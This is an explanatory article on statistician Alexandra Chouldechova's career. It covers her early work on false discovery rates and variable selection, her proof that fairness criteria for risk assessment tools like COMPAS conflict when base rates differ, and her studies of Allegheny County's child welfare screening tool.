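# Alexandra Chouldechova: from statistics at Stanford to algorithmic fairness and the measurement of generative AI

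## Who is Alexandra Chouldechova, and what did she learn as a statistician at Stanford?

Alexandra Chouldechova, who also publishes as Alex Chouldechova, is a statistician who studies the errors that automated systems make and how those errors differ between groups of people. Her best-known result concerns risk assessment tools, which estimate a person's chance of an outcome, such as reoffending, to inform an official's decision. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), she proved that several fairness criteria for such tools cannot all hold at once when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. Before that, she worked mostly on the more technical question of how many of the findings reported from an analysis of a large dataset are false.

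Chouldechova earned a bachelor's degree at the University of Toronto in 2009 and a doctorate in statistics at Stanford in 2014. That year she joined Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon University's school of information systems and public policy, where she was a professor until 2024, according to her Microsoft Research staff page, *Alex Chouldechova*. She now works in New York in Microsoft Research's group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI (FATE). She has also been a 2020 research fellow at the Partnership on AI, an Amazon Scholar, and a member of Pittsburgh's task force on public algorithms.

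According to an early Carnegie Mellon University faculty page, *Alexandra Chouldechova*, her main interests were high-dimensional statistics and large-scale hypothesis testing, and she was also looking for ways to apply modern methods in the social sciences.

### Who should judge a search engine?

While at Stanford, Chouldechova also worked at Google and the security software company Symantec on statistical methods for evaluating information retrieval systems, such as search engines. Her work at Google led to a paper with David Mease, who worked there.

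Search companies commonly pay people to judge results for queries that strangers typed. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, tested whether the person who typed a query is a better judge of its results. Over 19 weeks they collected 23,530 queries from paid assessors, who chose them from their own search histories. The assessors then compared two sets of ten results side by side, for their own queries and for other people's. The screen didn't show whose query it was. In five experiments the researchers deliberately made one set worse. In one of these, which used long queries, the worse set was what Google returned after they deleted the query's third word.

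Owners favored the better set more strongly than non-owners did in all five experiments, though the gap was statistically significant in only three. A stronger preference reduces the number of assessors an experiment needs, which is inversely proportional to the square of the average preference. If the preference is half as strong, the experiment needs four times as many people. In the deleted-word experiment, 24 owners would have been enough to detect the difference, compared with 43 non-owners, a reduction of 44%. In another experiment, using owners would not have reduced the number needed.

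The instructions asked assessors which side they would prefer if they had issued the query. That preference is the study's *estimand*, the quantity it sets out to estimate. Asking a stranger to guess and asking the person who issued the query are two methods of estimating it. A company can collect thousands of strangers' guesses and get a very precise estimate of something slightly different from what it wanted to know.

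A sixth experiment came close to showing this. It tested a change Google was considering, which assessors had disliked but which looked nearly neutral in live traffic. The owners' scores were also nearly neutral. Chouldechova and Mease could not disclose the change or the traffic data, and they conceded that readers would not find the case convincing. Another weakness is that the other five experiments take Google's ranking as the standard of quality, on the principle that any reshuffling makes it worse on average. The volunteered queries were also atypical, with roughly half the spelling errors of ordinary American queries.

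### The dissertation

Stanford's record of Chouldechova's 2014 dissertation, *False discovery rate control for spatial data*, lists Emmanuel Candès and Robert Tibshirani as primary advisors and David Siegmund as a further advisor. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of reported findings that are false. If a laboratory reports 50 genes while holding this rate to 10%, it should expect no more than about five of them to be mistakes.

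Analysts of spatial data may want to pick out the regions of a noisy map where something real is going on. The usual procedure tests the map point by point and controls the share of flagged points that are false, but readers of the map care about regions. If the procedure flags 100 points, of which 95 form one large, real region and five are isolated flukes, only 5% of the points are false, but five of the six reported regions are. Chouldechova showed that the pointwise procedure generally fails to control the share of reported regions that are false, which she called the clusterwise false discovery rate. She developed methods that do control it when the high peaks of the noise scatter approximately at random, as a Poisson process. Taking the size of each cluster into account could also make the methods considerably better at finding real regions.

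### GAMSEL: zero, straight or curved

Her other early work dealt with choosing variables for a predictive model. A linear model adds up one term per variable, each a slope multiplied by the variable's value. An additive model, which Trevor Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in 1986, allows each term to be a smooth curve, so the effect of age, for example, can rise and then level off. When there are many candidate variables and most are irrelevant, an analyst wants a model that leaves those out. For linear models, the lasso, which Tibshirani published in 1996, does this by penalizing each slope in proportion to its absolute size. A variable that improves the fit too little to offset its penalty gets a slope of exactly zero.

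Chouldechova and Hastie (2015), in *Generalized Additive Model Selection*, extended the idea to additive models. Their method, GAMSEL, gives variable *j* a slope $\alpha_j$ and a set of curve coefficients $\beta_j$, and chooses them all by minimizing

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|y-\alpha_0-\sum_j \alpha_j x_j-\sum_j U_j\beta_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j\Big(\gamma|\alpha_j|+(1-\gamma)\|\beta_j\|_{D_j^*}\Big)+\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\psi_j\beta_j^{T}D_j\beta_j .$$

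The first part is the squared error between the outcomes $y$ and the model's predictions, where $\alpha_0$ is a constant and $U_j$ holds a small set of curve shapes, typically ten, for the variable $x_j$. The second part is a penalty for including slopes and curves in the model. Its overall level is $\lambda$, and $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1, divides it between slopes and curves. The matrix $D_j^*$ increases the penalty for wigglier shapes. The last part limits how much each curve can bend, even when $\lambda$ is zero.

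The penalty sets two thresholds. The algorithm takes each variable in turn and calculates what the rest of the model leaves unexplained. To set the slope, it measures the variable's association with that remainder and shrinks it toward zero by $\gamma\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.4$, an association of 0.9 becomes a slope of 0.5, and an association of 0.3 becomes a slope of zero. The curve coefficients are all zero unless their combined association with the remainder exceeds $(1-\gamma)\lambda$, here 0.6. A variable that exceeds neither threshold has no effect in the model. One that exceeds only the first has a straight-line effect, and one that exceeds the second has a curved effect. As $\lambda$ falls, variables typically move from zero through linear to curved.

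Chouldechova and Hastie illustrated this on synthetic data with 12 variables, of which three had linear effects, three had curved effects and six had none. After 30 of the 50 steps in which the procedure lowers $\lambda$, it had set all six variables with no effect to zero, along with one that had a linear effect. It approximated the other two linear effects well and followed the three curves reasonably well.

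Two error rates describe such an outcome. The *false positive rate* is the share of actual negatives that a method wrongly flags, in this case none of the six irrelevant variables. The *false negative rate* is the share of actual positives that it misses, in this case one of six. The false discovery rate is instead the share of the method's reported findings that are false, and it can differ greatly from the false positive rate. If a method screens 1,000 irrelevant variables and ten relevant ones, and keeps ten of each, its false positive rate is 1% but its false discovery rate is 50%.

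The closest method for comparison was SpAM, an earlier method that decides whether a variable enters the model but does not separate linear effects from curved ones. On simulated data with 200 observations and 30 variables, ten of them relevant, GAMSEL had the lower false discovery rate at every noise level when all ten effects were linear, and also when six were linear and four curved. SpAM did slightly better when all ten were curved and the noise was low. GAMSEL's advantage therefore depends on some effects being linear, which Chouldechova and her coauthor thought a fair assumption in many applications.

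GAMSEL was faster than step.gam, an existing routine that tries one change to the model at a time, and about as accurate. On a problem of the same size, GAMSEL took 1.24 seconds on average and step.gam took 41.7. With 600 observations and 90 variables, GAMSEL took 9.1 seconds, while step.gam took 606 seconds for its first 30 steps alone. In a test on sorting junk email, GAMSEL misclassified 5.5% of new messages, compared with an earlier result of 5.3% for step.gam.

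Microsoft Research's list of her publications dates the GAMSEL paper to June 2015, after she moved to Carnegie Mellon, but the method belongs to the Stanford tradition of Hastie and Tibshirani. Another team had independently developed a similar method, SPLAM, in 2014.

### ForwardStop: where to stop adding variables

GAMSEL produces a sequence of models, and Chouldechova and Hastie used cross-validation to choose among them. Cross-validation favors the model that best predicts data left out of the fit, but it reveals little about how many of the chosen variables are truly related to the outcome. Max Grazier G'Sell, Stefan Wager, Chouldechova and Tibshirani addressed this problem for methods that add variables one by one in *Sequential Selection Procedures and False Discovery Rate Control* (2013). The *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* published the paper in February 2016.

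Each time a variable is added, the analyst tests the null hypothesis that it contributes nothing. The test gives a p-value, which tends to be small if the variable does contribute and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if it doesn't. The standard way to control the false discovery rate, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values and selects the smallest, wherever they occur in the sequence. But here the order is fixed, so an analyst who wants the third variable has to take the first and second as well, and can only decide where to stop.

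The ForwardStop rule transforms each p-value into $-\log(1-p)$, using the natural logarithm, and keeps a running average. For a target false discovery rate $\alpha$ it stops at

$$\hat{k}=\max\Big\{k:\ -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(1-p_i)\le\alpha\Big\},$$

the last position at which the average is no higher than the target. If no position qualifies, it keeps nothing. Take four p-values in order, with a target of 0.10:

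| Position | p-value | Transformed value | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.511 | 0.148 |

The rule keeps the first three variables. *Selective Sequential Model Selection* (2015) gives the intuition for the rule. An irrelevant variable's transformed value averages exactly 1, while a strong real effect adds almost nothing to the sum. So the sum is a rough count of the irrelevant variables so far, and dividing it by *k* estimates their share.

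One large p-value doesn't necessarily end the search, because ForwardStop uses the *last* qualifying position. If the example had two more variables, each with a p-value of 0.001, the average would drop to 0.099 at position six and ForwardStop would keep all six. A simpler rule that stops at the first p-value above 0.10 would still keep only three.

G'Sell and colleagues proved that ForwardStop holds the false discovery rate to its target even when irrelevant variables are scattered among the real ones, provided that the p-values of the irrelevant variables are independent. They then applied it, with a target of 20%, to HIV drug resistance data covering 1,005 subjects and mutations at 202 locations. For the drug abacavir, it selected 16 locations, of which an earlier study supported 15. The simpler rule, stopping at the first p-value above 0.2, found eight, all supported. For another drug,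 D4T, ForwardStop selected 18 locations and the earlier study supported 14, leaving 22% unsupported. This is consistent with the target, which applies to the average over many datasets, and an unsupported location may still be real. However, neighboring p-values in this application depend on one another, and the researchers treated them as independent, so the theorem does not strictly cover the example.

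They also offered a stricter rule, StrongStop, which limits the chance of making even one false discovery. It works through the p-values from the end of the list, and its guarantee holds only if every real effect comes before every irrelevant variable. For the drug DDI, StrongStop found 12 supported locations and ForwardStop found three, so the stricter guarantee did not always mean fewer findings. They left open what counts as a false discovery when an irrelevant variable is strongly correlated with a relevant one.

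Other statisticians soon used and extended the rules. Rina Barber and Ang Li generalized ForwardStop into a family of methods, called accumulation tests, by allowing other transformations of the p-values. *Automated Selection of r for the r Largest Order Statistics Approach* (2016) applied both rules to the statistics of extreme events, where an analyst must decide how many of the largest observations to include in a model and the tests again come in a fixed order.

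## How did she come to fairness, and what did she prove?

Chouldechova's early page at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College describes work on anomaly detection, particularly what a statistician can infer when a dataset contains several anomalies at once, which is close to the subject of her dissertation. It does not list fairness among her interests. By early 2020 the university was describing her teaching and research as focused on fairness in predictive modeling.

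Chouldechova turned to fairness in 2016. According to *The bias detectives* (Courtland, 2018), she had already been thinking about bias in algorithms when Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, asked her that year to check its child welfare screening tool. That May, a public dispute also broke out over COMPAS, a risk assessment tool for criminal defendants.

### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. For *Machine Bias*, ProPublica journalists obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among defendants who faced no new charges, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those charged again, black defendants were only about half as likely as white defendants to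 have a low-risk score.

Northpointe replied that its scores were right about 60% of the time for both races, and that a test that is equally accurate for all groups cannot be biased. The Washington Post (2016) reported that the Wisconsin Supreme Court cited the controversy in a ruling that upheld the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

In October 2016 Chouldechova posted the first version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which the journal *Big Data* published in 2017. She pointed out that COMPAS had passed the standard check for racial bias used in educational and psychological testing, while ProPublica's check seemed to show that it was biased. Her paper explains how both results could be true of the same tool.

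### The identity

The *base rate* is how common the predicted outcome is in a group, here the share of defendants who reoffend. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, here the share of high-risk defendants who reoffend. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that it had about the same PPV for both races, a criterion called *predictive parity*. ProPublica's complaint was about the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR). Chouldechova used the term *error rate balance* to mean that both of these rates are equal across groups.

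The quantities are linked by counting. Suppose a tool scores $N$ people and the base rate is $p$. Then $pN$ people reoffend, and the tool flags a share $1-\mathrm{FNR}$ of them. By the definition of PPV, each correctly flagged person comes with $(1-\mathrm{PPV})/\mathrm{PPV}$ wrongly flagged ones. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the $(1-p)N$ people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

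$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR}).$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are identical for both. The false positive rates must then differ in proportion to $p/(1-p)$, the odds of reoffending. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each:

| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
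|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 | 240 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 400 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 200 | 160 |
| All who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

The identity holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, including a judge's, so a better algorithm or a larger dataset can't remove the gap. The only exception is a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in both groups, whatever their base rates.

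In the 2016 version of her paper, Chouldechova treated calibration, the testing profession's criterion, as a guarantee of equal PPVs. She called a score calibrated if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. But the "high risk" label covers several scores. If the people labeled high risk mostly score 9 or 10 in one group and 5 or 6 in the other, the first group will have the higher PPV even though each score corresponds to the same reoffense rate in both groups. In the February 2017 revision, Chouldechova separated calibration from predictive parity, which requires equal PPVs, and based the theorem on predictive parity.

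### Broward County, and what follows for penalties

Her data covered 6,150 of the Broward defendants, 3,696 of them black and 2,454 white. Following ProPublica, she counted scores above 4 as high risk. The PPVs below come from ProPublica's later report on her analysis.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
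| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

If the PPVs and false negative rates had been equal for both groups, these base rates would have made the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was nearly 2, mainly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. The theorem makes some imbalance unavoidable, but it does not determine the size of each gap. Some critics thought the cutoff of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance there too.

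She then asked what such errors would do to people. Imagine a rule that gives every low-risk defendant the minimum penalty $t_{\min}$ and every high-risk defendant the maximum $t_{\max}$. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalty for black defendants exceeds that for white defendants by

$$(t_{\max}-t_{\min})(\mathrm{FPR}_b-\mathrm{FPR}_w),$$

where *b* and *w* stand for the two groups. Among people who do reoffend, the difference is $(t_{\max}-t_{\min})(\mathrm{FNR}_w-\mathrm{FNR}_b)$. If low risk meant no jail and high risk meant a year, the Broward error rates would give black defendants about 2.6 more months on average among non-reoffenders and 2.4 more among reoffenders.

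The gap persisted among defendants with few prior offenses, including those facing only misdemeanor charges, so it does not come only from defendants with long records or serious charges. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones. Adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offenses and severity of charge reduced that ratio to 1.72.

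Chouldechova also applied two hypothetical sentencing rules to the data, with penalty ranges modeled on Pennsylvania's guidelines. One was the two-level rule above, and the other raised the sentence steadily with the score. Black defendants received longer average sentences under both, except in the most serious charge category, where there were few cases. Real judges are not bound by such rules, so this shows how unequal penalties could arise but is not evidence that they did. The argument reverses when a high score brings help, as when federal probation officers use one such tool to decide who needs more support.

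### A parallel theorem

ProPublica reported that four groups of researchers, working separately, reached the same conclusion that year. The best-known of the parallel results is in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), which uses probability scores and needs no cutoff. The paper sets three conditions. Of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 0.7, 70% should turn out positive, which here means that they reoffend. The average score of people who turn out positive should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who turn out negative.

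The proof takes a few lines. By the first condition, the scores in a group add up to its number of positives, $\mu$. Let $x$ be the average score of negatives and $y$ that of positives, which the other two conditions make the same in both groups. A group of $N$ people then satisfies

$$(N-\mu)x+\mu y=\mu.$$

For two groups of 100 people, one with 50 positives and the other with 40, the equations are $50x+50y=50$ and $60x+40y=40$. The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which is perfect prediction. When the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same and have other solutions. Perfect prediction and equal base rates are the only two exceptions, and even meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates.

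Kleinberg and his coauthors' requirement is in one respect stronger than Chouldechova's, since it constrains low scores as well as high ones. A tool with no false positives is therefore an exception to her theorem, but it is an exception to theirs only if it also has no false negatives. Kleinberg and his coauthors expressly declined to recommend how to resolve the conflict. Chouldechova's paper goes further on that point by connecting the error rates to penalties.

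### Are unequal error rates unfair?

Sharad Goel, a computer scientist then at Stanford, told Courtland that the unequal error rates are more or less a statistical artifact, reflecting that one group is harder to make predictions about. A gap can arise even when the scores are correct. Suppose everyone has either a 60% or a 20% chance of reoffending, and a tool assigns each person the right risk and flags those at 60%. In a group where half are at 60%, the base rate is 40% and the false positive rate is 33%. In a group where three quarters are at 60%, the base rate is 50% and the false positive rate is 60%. The tool treats people with the same risk identically, and equalizing the two false positive rates would require treating some of them differently.

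The best reply is that all of this is true but doesn't settle the matter. Someone who would not have reoffended has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of jail, but faces one because of what other members of the group do. Nathan Srebro, a computer scientist who had proposed equal error rates as a definition of nondiscrimination, said in ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that without them, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty" of the algorithm.

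The base rates are also a problem because the data record new charges, not new crimes. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders in one group are more likely to be caught, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing. That weakens the objection, which depends on the measured rates being accurate. It also weakens ProPublica's figures, since a "false positive" may be someone who reoffended without being caught.

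Goel's point is a good reply to anyone who concludes from unequal error rates alone that the tool is defective. It is a much less persuasive defense of jailing people based on their scores, where the question is who should suffer from errors that nobody can eliminate.

### What she concluded

Chouldechova wrote that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and that a tool that meets a given fairness criterion may still cause harm depending on how people use it. Courtland lists her among the researchers who thought it unclear whether unequal error rates indicate bias.

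She was more definite about what to do. An agency can give up equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or equal PPVs. She thought giving up either of the first two was generally undesirable. For instance, if the tool kept the PPV for black defendants at 59% and lowered their false positive rate to the white level, it would miss about 70% of those who reoffend. The preferred approach, "at least in some cases," may be to let the PPVs differ and equalize both error rates, possibly by using a different cutoff for each group. In the 2016 version she had also warned that balance overall does not guarantee balance within subgroups, such as people with no prior offenses, so someone has to decide how fine the comparison should be.

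Chouldechova told ProPublica that outcomes might be a better basis for defining fairness. To equalize them, she said, "you would have to treat people differently." She had tried this on the Broward data by changing how the scores were interpreted, which made them wrong equally often for black and white defendants. Their positive predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for black defendants.

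The identity suggests that this improvement had a drawback. If the white cutoff did not move, as the unchanged 59% implies, black defendants now had roughly the white error rates. Their false positive rate would have fallen from 45% to about 23%, but the share of reoffenders missed would have risen from 28% to nearly half. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who would not. She cited estimates that agencies treat a false negative as 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false positive.

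Equal error rates are not always hard to reach. In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), researchers trained many new models on the COMPAS data. Some models erred more against white defendants and others more against nonwhite defendants, and the average across models was close to even. This is compatible with the theorem, which rules out equal error rates only in combination with equal PPVs.

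Chouldechova argued that courts should not abandon risk assessment tools because of negative headlines. She noted a large literature that found the tools more accurate than professional judgment.

### Comparing models and treating groups differently

In her next paper, *Fairer and more accurate, but for whom?* (2017), Chouldechova and G'Sell took up the warning about finer comparisons. They compared COMPAS with a simple count of prior offenses. The two had similar overall accuracies, 66% and 64%, but disagreed about 32% of defendants.

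To find where the disagreement mattered, they calculated the racial gap in false positive rates under each model and subtracted one gap from the other. Their procedure tests whether this difference varies with characteristics such as age or sex. It splits the defendants on the characteristic with the strongest evidence of variation, then repeats the test within each group. Running so many tests would turn up some differences by chance, so the procedure corrects the p-values for the number of tests, a problem she knew from her work on false discoveries. It needs only each model's predictions, so it works on proprietary tools.

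The procedure found seven subgroups. Among young men, the racial gap was large under COMPAS and almost zero under the count of prior offenses. Differences in base rates cannot explain that contrast, since both models scored the same people. This qualifies the impossibility result. Base rates may guarantee some gap, but the choice of model still influences which people it affects.

The remark about treating people differently led to another paper. US employment law distinguishes disparate treatment, which includes decisions based explicitly on a protected characteristic such as sex, from disparate impact, in which neutral rules have unjustified unequal effects. Some computer scientists had tried to avoid both with algorithms that use the protected characteristic during training but not when making decisions. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova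 and McAuley (2017) argued that such algorithms often reintroduce unequal treatment in a worse form.

They illustrated this with a synthetic hiring dataset in which past employers had selected only on work experience, and women averaged five years to men's 11. An ordinary model hired more men. An algorithm of the kind they criticized nearly closed the gap by giving weight to hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but correlated with sex. It rejected some short-haired women the ordinary model would have hired and helped some long-haired men.

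Lipton and his coauthors proved that openly using a separate cutoff for each group is the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity in hiring rates. Narrowing a gap loses the least accuracy when the employer accepts the strongest rejected candidates from the disadvantaged group and rejects the weakest accepted candidates from the other. An algorithm without access to group membership has to infer it from proxies, and will make some of these swaps in the wrong order. The proof does not address whether separate cutoffs are legal, which was in dispute. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) later drew on the result to argue that methods which enforce parity without regard to the causes of a disparity can amplify the injustice they are meant to correct.

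By then Chouldechova was also helping to set the field's agenda. In March 2018 she and Aaron Roth, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, convened about fifty experts in Philadelphia. Chouldechova and Roth judged in their report on the meeting, *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), that the basic science was still in its infancy. Criteria such as equal error rates are easy to check but protect only the average member of a group. The main alternative, treating similar individuals similarly, requires an agreed measure of similarity, and choosing one is itself a hard question of fairness. They saw promise in a middle course, applying the group criteria to a very large number of overlapping subgroups.

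They also stressed that the studies of single decisions left out a lot. Several components that are each fair can combine into an unfair system. A court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if it releases that defendant, so past decisions shape the data for future models. Correcting biased data requires assumptions about how the bias arose, and researchers often cannot use the data to test those assumptions. A version of the report appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2020, and Stoyanovich and Wood included it in the readings for their course on responsible data science.

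## What did her Carnegie Mellon group find in tools that agencies used?

Chouldechova studied COMPAS using data that journalists had obtained. In Allegheny County she worked with the agency, so she could examine a tool's design, its data and how its users responded to it.

Allegheny County runs a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. For most calls, a screener decides whether to *screen in* the report, which means sending someone to investigate the family, or to screen it out. Since August 2016, screeners have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The score mainly reflects the chance that the county would remove a child from home within two years if it investigated. The first version also estimated the chance of another report if the county did not investigate. County leaders never accepted that measure, because people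 report families for many reasons that do not call for protective services.

The tool uses county records, such as those of earlier reports, jail time and use of public benefits, for everyone named in the report. It does not use the allegation, which only the screener hears. It can therefore pick up a long history that a hurried screener would overlook, but it can also miss an emergency.

Screeners and their supervisors see the score, but investigators don't, because an ethical review warned of confirmation bias. Families and their lawyers don't see it either, according to Associated Press (AP) reporting carried by the Pulitzer Center. In the first version, a removal score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory" screen-in, though a supervisor could overrule it.

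Chouldechova first evaluated the tool and then helped build it. The county awarded the contract in 2014 to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* lists the team's members, including Emily Putnam-Hornstein of the University of Southern California but not Chouldechova. She came in to check the tool for bias in 2016 and began analyzing the data in early 2017. That April the research team started rebuilding the model, and she became a coauthor of the work. In her talk *Statistical challenges in algorithmic fairness and accountability*, she described her part as "developing, deploying and evaluating" the tool. The county commissioned a separate impact evaluation from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford.

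### The 2018 case study

*A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening* (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018) described the tool's first year and the rebuild. The researchers had 76,964 records from 2010 to 2014, one for each child in each report. Over a slightly longer period before the tool was in use, the county screened out 52% of reports, and 53% of the children in those reports were reported again within two years. Among children whose reports the county screened in, 13% were living outside the home within two years.

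The researchers disclosed two mistakes in the original testing. Siblings from the same report could end up in both the training data and the test data, and the developers had chosen the model's 71 variables using all the data, including the test cases. Both mistakes made the tool look more accurate than it was, so the researchers made a copy of the model without them and compared it with newer methods on 14,417 fresh records. In the table, the riskiest 25% of cases count as flagged.

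| Model | AUC | Removals flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the original | 0.74 | 54% | 20% |
| Random forest | 0.77 | 58% | 20% |
| XGBoost | 0.80 | 61% | 19% |

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who was later removed than to one who was not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

The copy also had a racial imbalance. Among children with the top score of 20, the county later removed 50% of black children but only 30% of white children. A white child with a 20 had about the same chance of removal as a black child with an 18. False positive rates were also significantly higher for mixed-race children. Chouldechova told Courtland that the model had some "pretty undesirable properties." The random forest reduced the mismatch at low scores, but some remained at high ones.

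A better model would not have been enough, because screeners were not following the score closely. Supervisors overruled nearly one in four mandatory screen-ins, and some did so more than others. Screeners rated risk and safety themselves before seeing the score, and their decisions matched those ratings much better than they matched the score. Chouldechova and colleagues concluded that fairness depends on the process as well as the model.

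They also proposed a thought experiment, the *oracle test*, in which an oracle always knows which children the county will remove. Any objection that still applies to the oracle is not about accuracy. For example, the oracle's predictions would not show whether removal is the right thing to predict, or whether help for the family could prevent it.

### When the score was wrong

A fault in the first version created an unplanned experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so screeners sometimes saw a different score from the one the model should have produced. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the displayed and correct scores with what screeners did. The 11,802 reports it used, from 2015 to 2017, excluded those the law required the county to investigate.

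The tool changed which reports screeners investigated, although the overall share they investigated stayed at about 45%. Among reports whose correct score was high enough for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

However, screeners did not follow wrong scores blindly. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. When the screen showed a mandatory label, they investigated 66% of reports overall but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were worse at resisting scores that were too high, though the effect was clear only at the top of the scale.

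None of this proves that screeners noticed an error, because someone who read the county's records and gave the score little weight would have made much the same decisions. But there is some evidence that the decisions were good. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, and for 15% of the rest. The investigators, who helped decide whether to open a case, had not seen the score.

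De-Arteaga and colleagues thought it mattered that screeners could still look up the original records and had learned the job without the tool. Newer staff might depend on the tool more. Experience does seem to affect screening decisions. Cheng and Chouldechova found in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* that senior hotline workers were far more likely to screen in reports, even after accounting for the score.

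Later research elsewhere also found that caseworkers made limited use of risk scores. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match a score. However, *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with a different tool in which giving workers access to the score reduced children's hospitalizations for conditions associated with maltreatment, while the overall rate of investigation did not change.

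### What families and caseworkers thought

In 2018 Chouldechova and her collaborators held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare services, agency employees and service providers. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues, 2019) reported that general distrust of the existing system was an important reason participants were uncomfortable with algorithms. The researchers suggested more transparency and better communication.

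Better communication has limits, though. In a talk titled *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, Chouldechova (2020) gave the example of offering home visits to young mothers. Participants approved of the offer. But telling a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of losing their child sounded like a threat, and participants opposed any mention of a statistical tool. She also said that many common ways of building and evaluating such tools "fail to be reliable, often for underappreciated reasons," and that even a reliable tool might not win the public's trust.

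The 2018 workshops were about particular design choices. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, including Chouldechova, asked whether agencies should use predictive tools at all. They worked independently of any agency and ran seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents with experience of the system.

Nineteen of the 32 people who answered a survey question disagreed that current tools would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Many said that agencies punished families instead of supporting them, and that prediction would bring more surveillance. Some who liked the tools thought they could reduce individual workers' biases while larger reforms were under way.

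Participants suggested other uses for the data. One, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care, said that six open cases meant the agency had failed to help six times, and were not evidence about the family. Several people wanted to use the records to evaluate agencies and caseworkers. Others proposed giving families money, or building a tool to advise teachers and other mandated reporters when *not* to report a family.

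The researchers recruited through personal contacts and an organization for affected parents, and spoke to few people who had been in foster care, so the sample was not representative. The study does provide a set of objections that a more accurate model would not resolve. Stapleton and colleagues argued against the current tools, a stronger position than Chouldechova took in her talks, where she described ways to make them more reliable.

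### The critics and the county

The political scientist Virginia Eubanks made the best-known early criticism. Courtland reported that she argued the tool's inputs are biased because people are more likely to report black and biracial families, and that it subjects poor families to extra scrutiny because they use the public services that supply its data. Allegheny County replied in 2018 that poverty "does not negate our responsibility to improve our decision-making capacity" for these children. In an earlier version of its web page on the tool, the county also said that before 2016, staff screened out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screened in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

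In spring 2022 the AP published an investigation, which the public radio station WHYY ran as *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. The AP questioned the tool's reliability and warned that it could harden racial disparities. According to NCJA's summary of the story, the tool showed a pattern of racial disparities among the children it flagged for mandatory neglect investigations. Officials answered that social workers could override the tool. The county also published a list of points in the story it considered inaccurate, and Carnegie Mellon researchers responded separately to the AP's account of their work.

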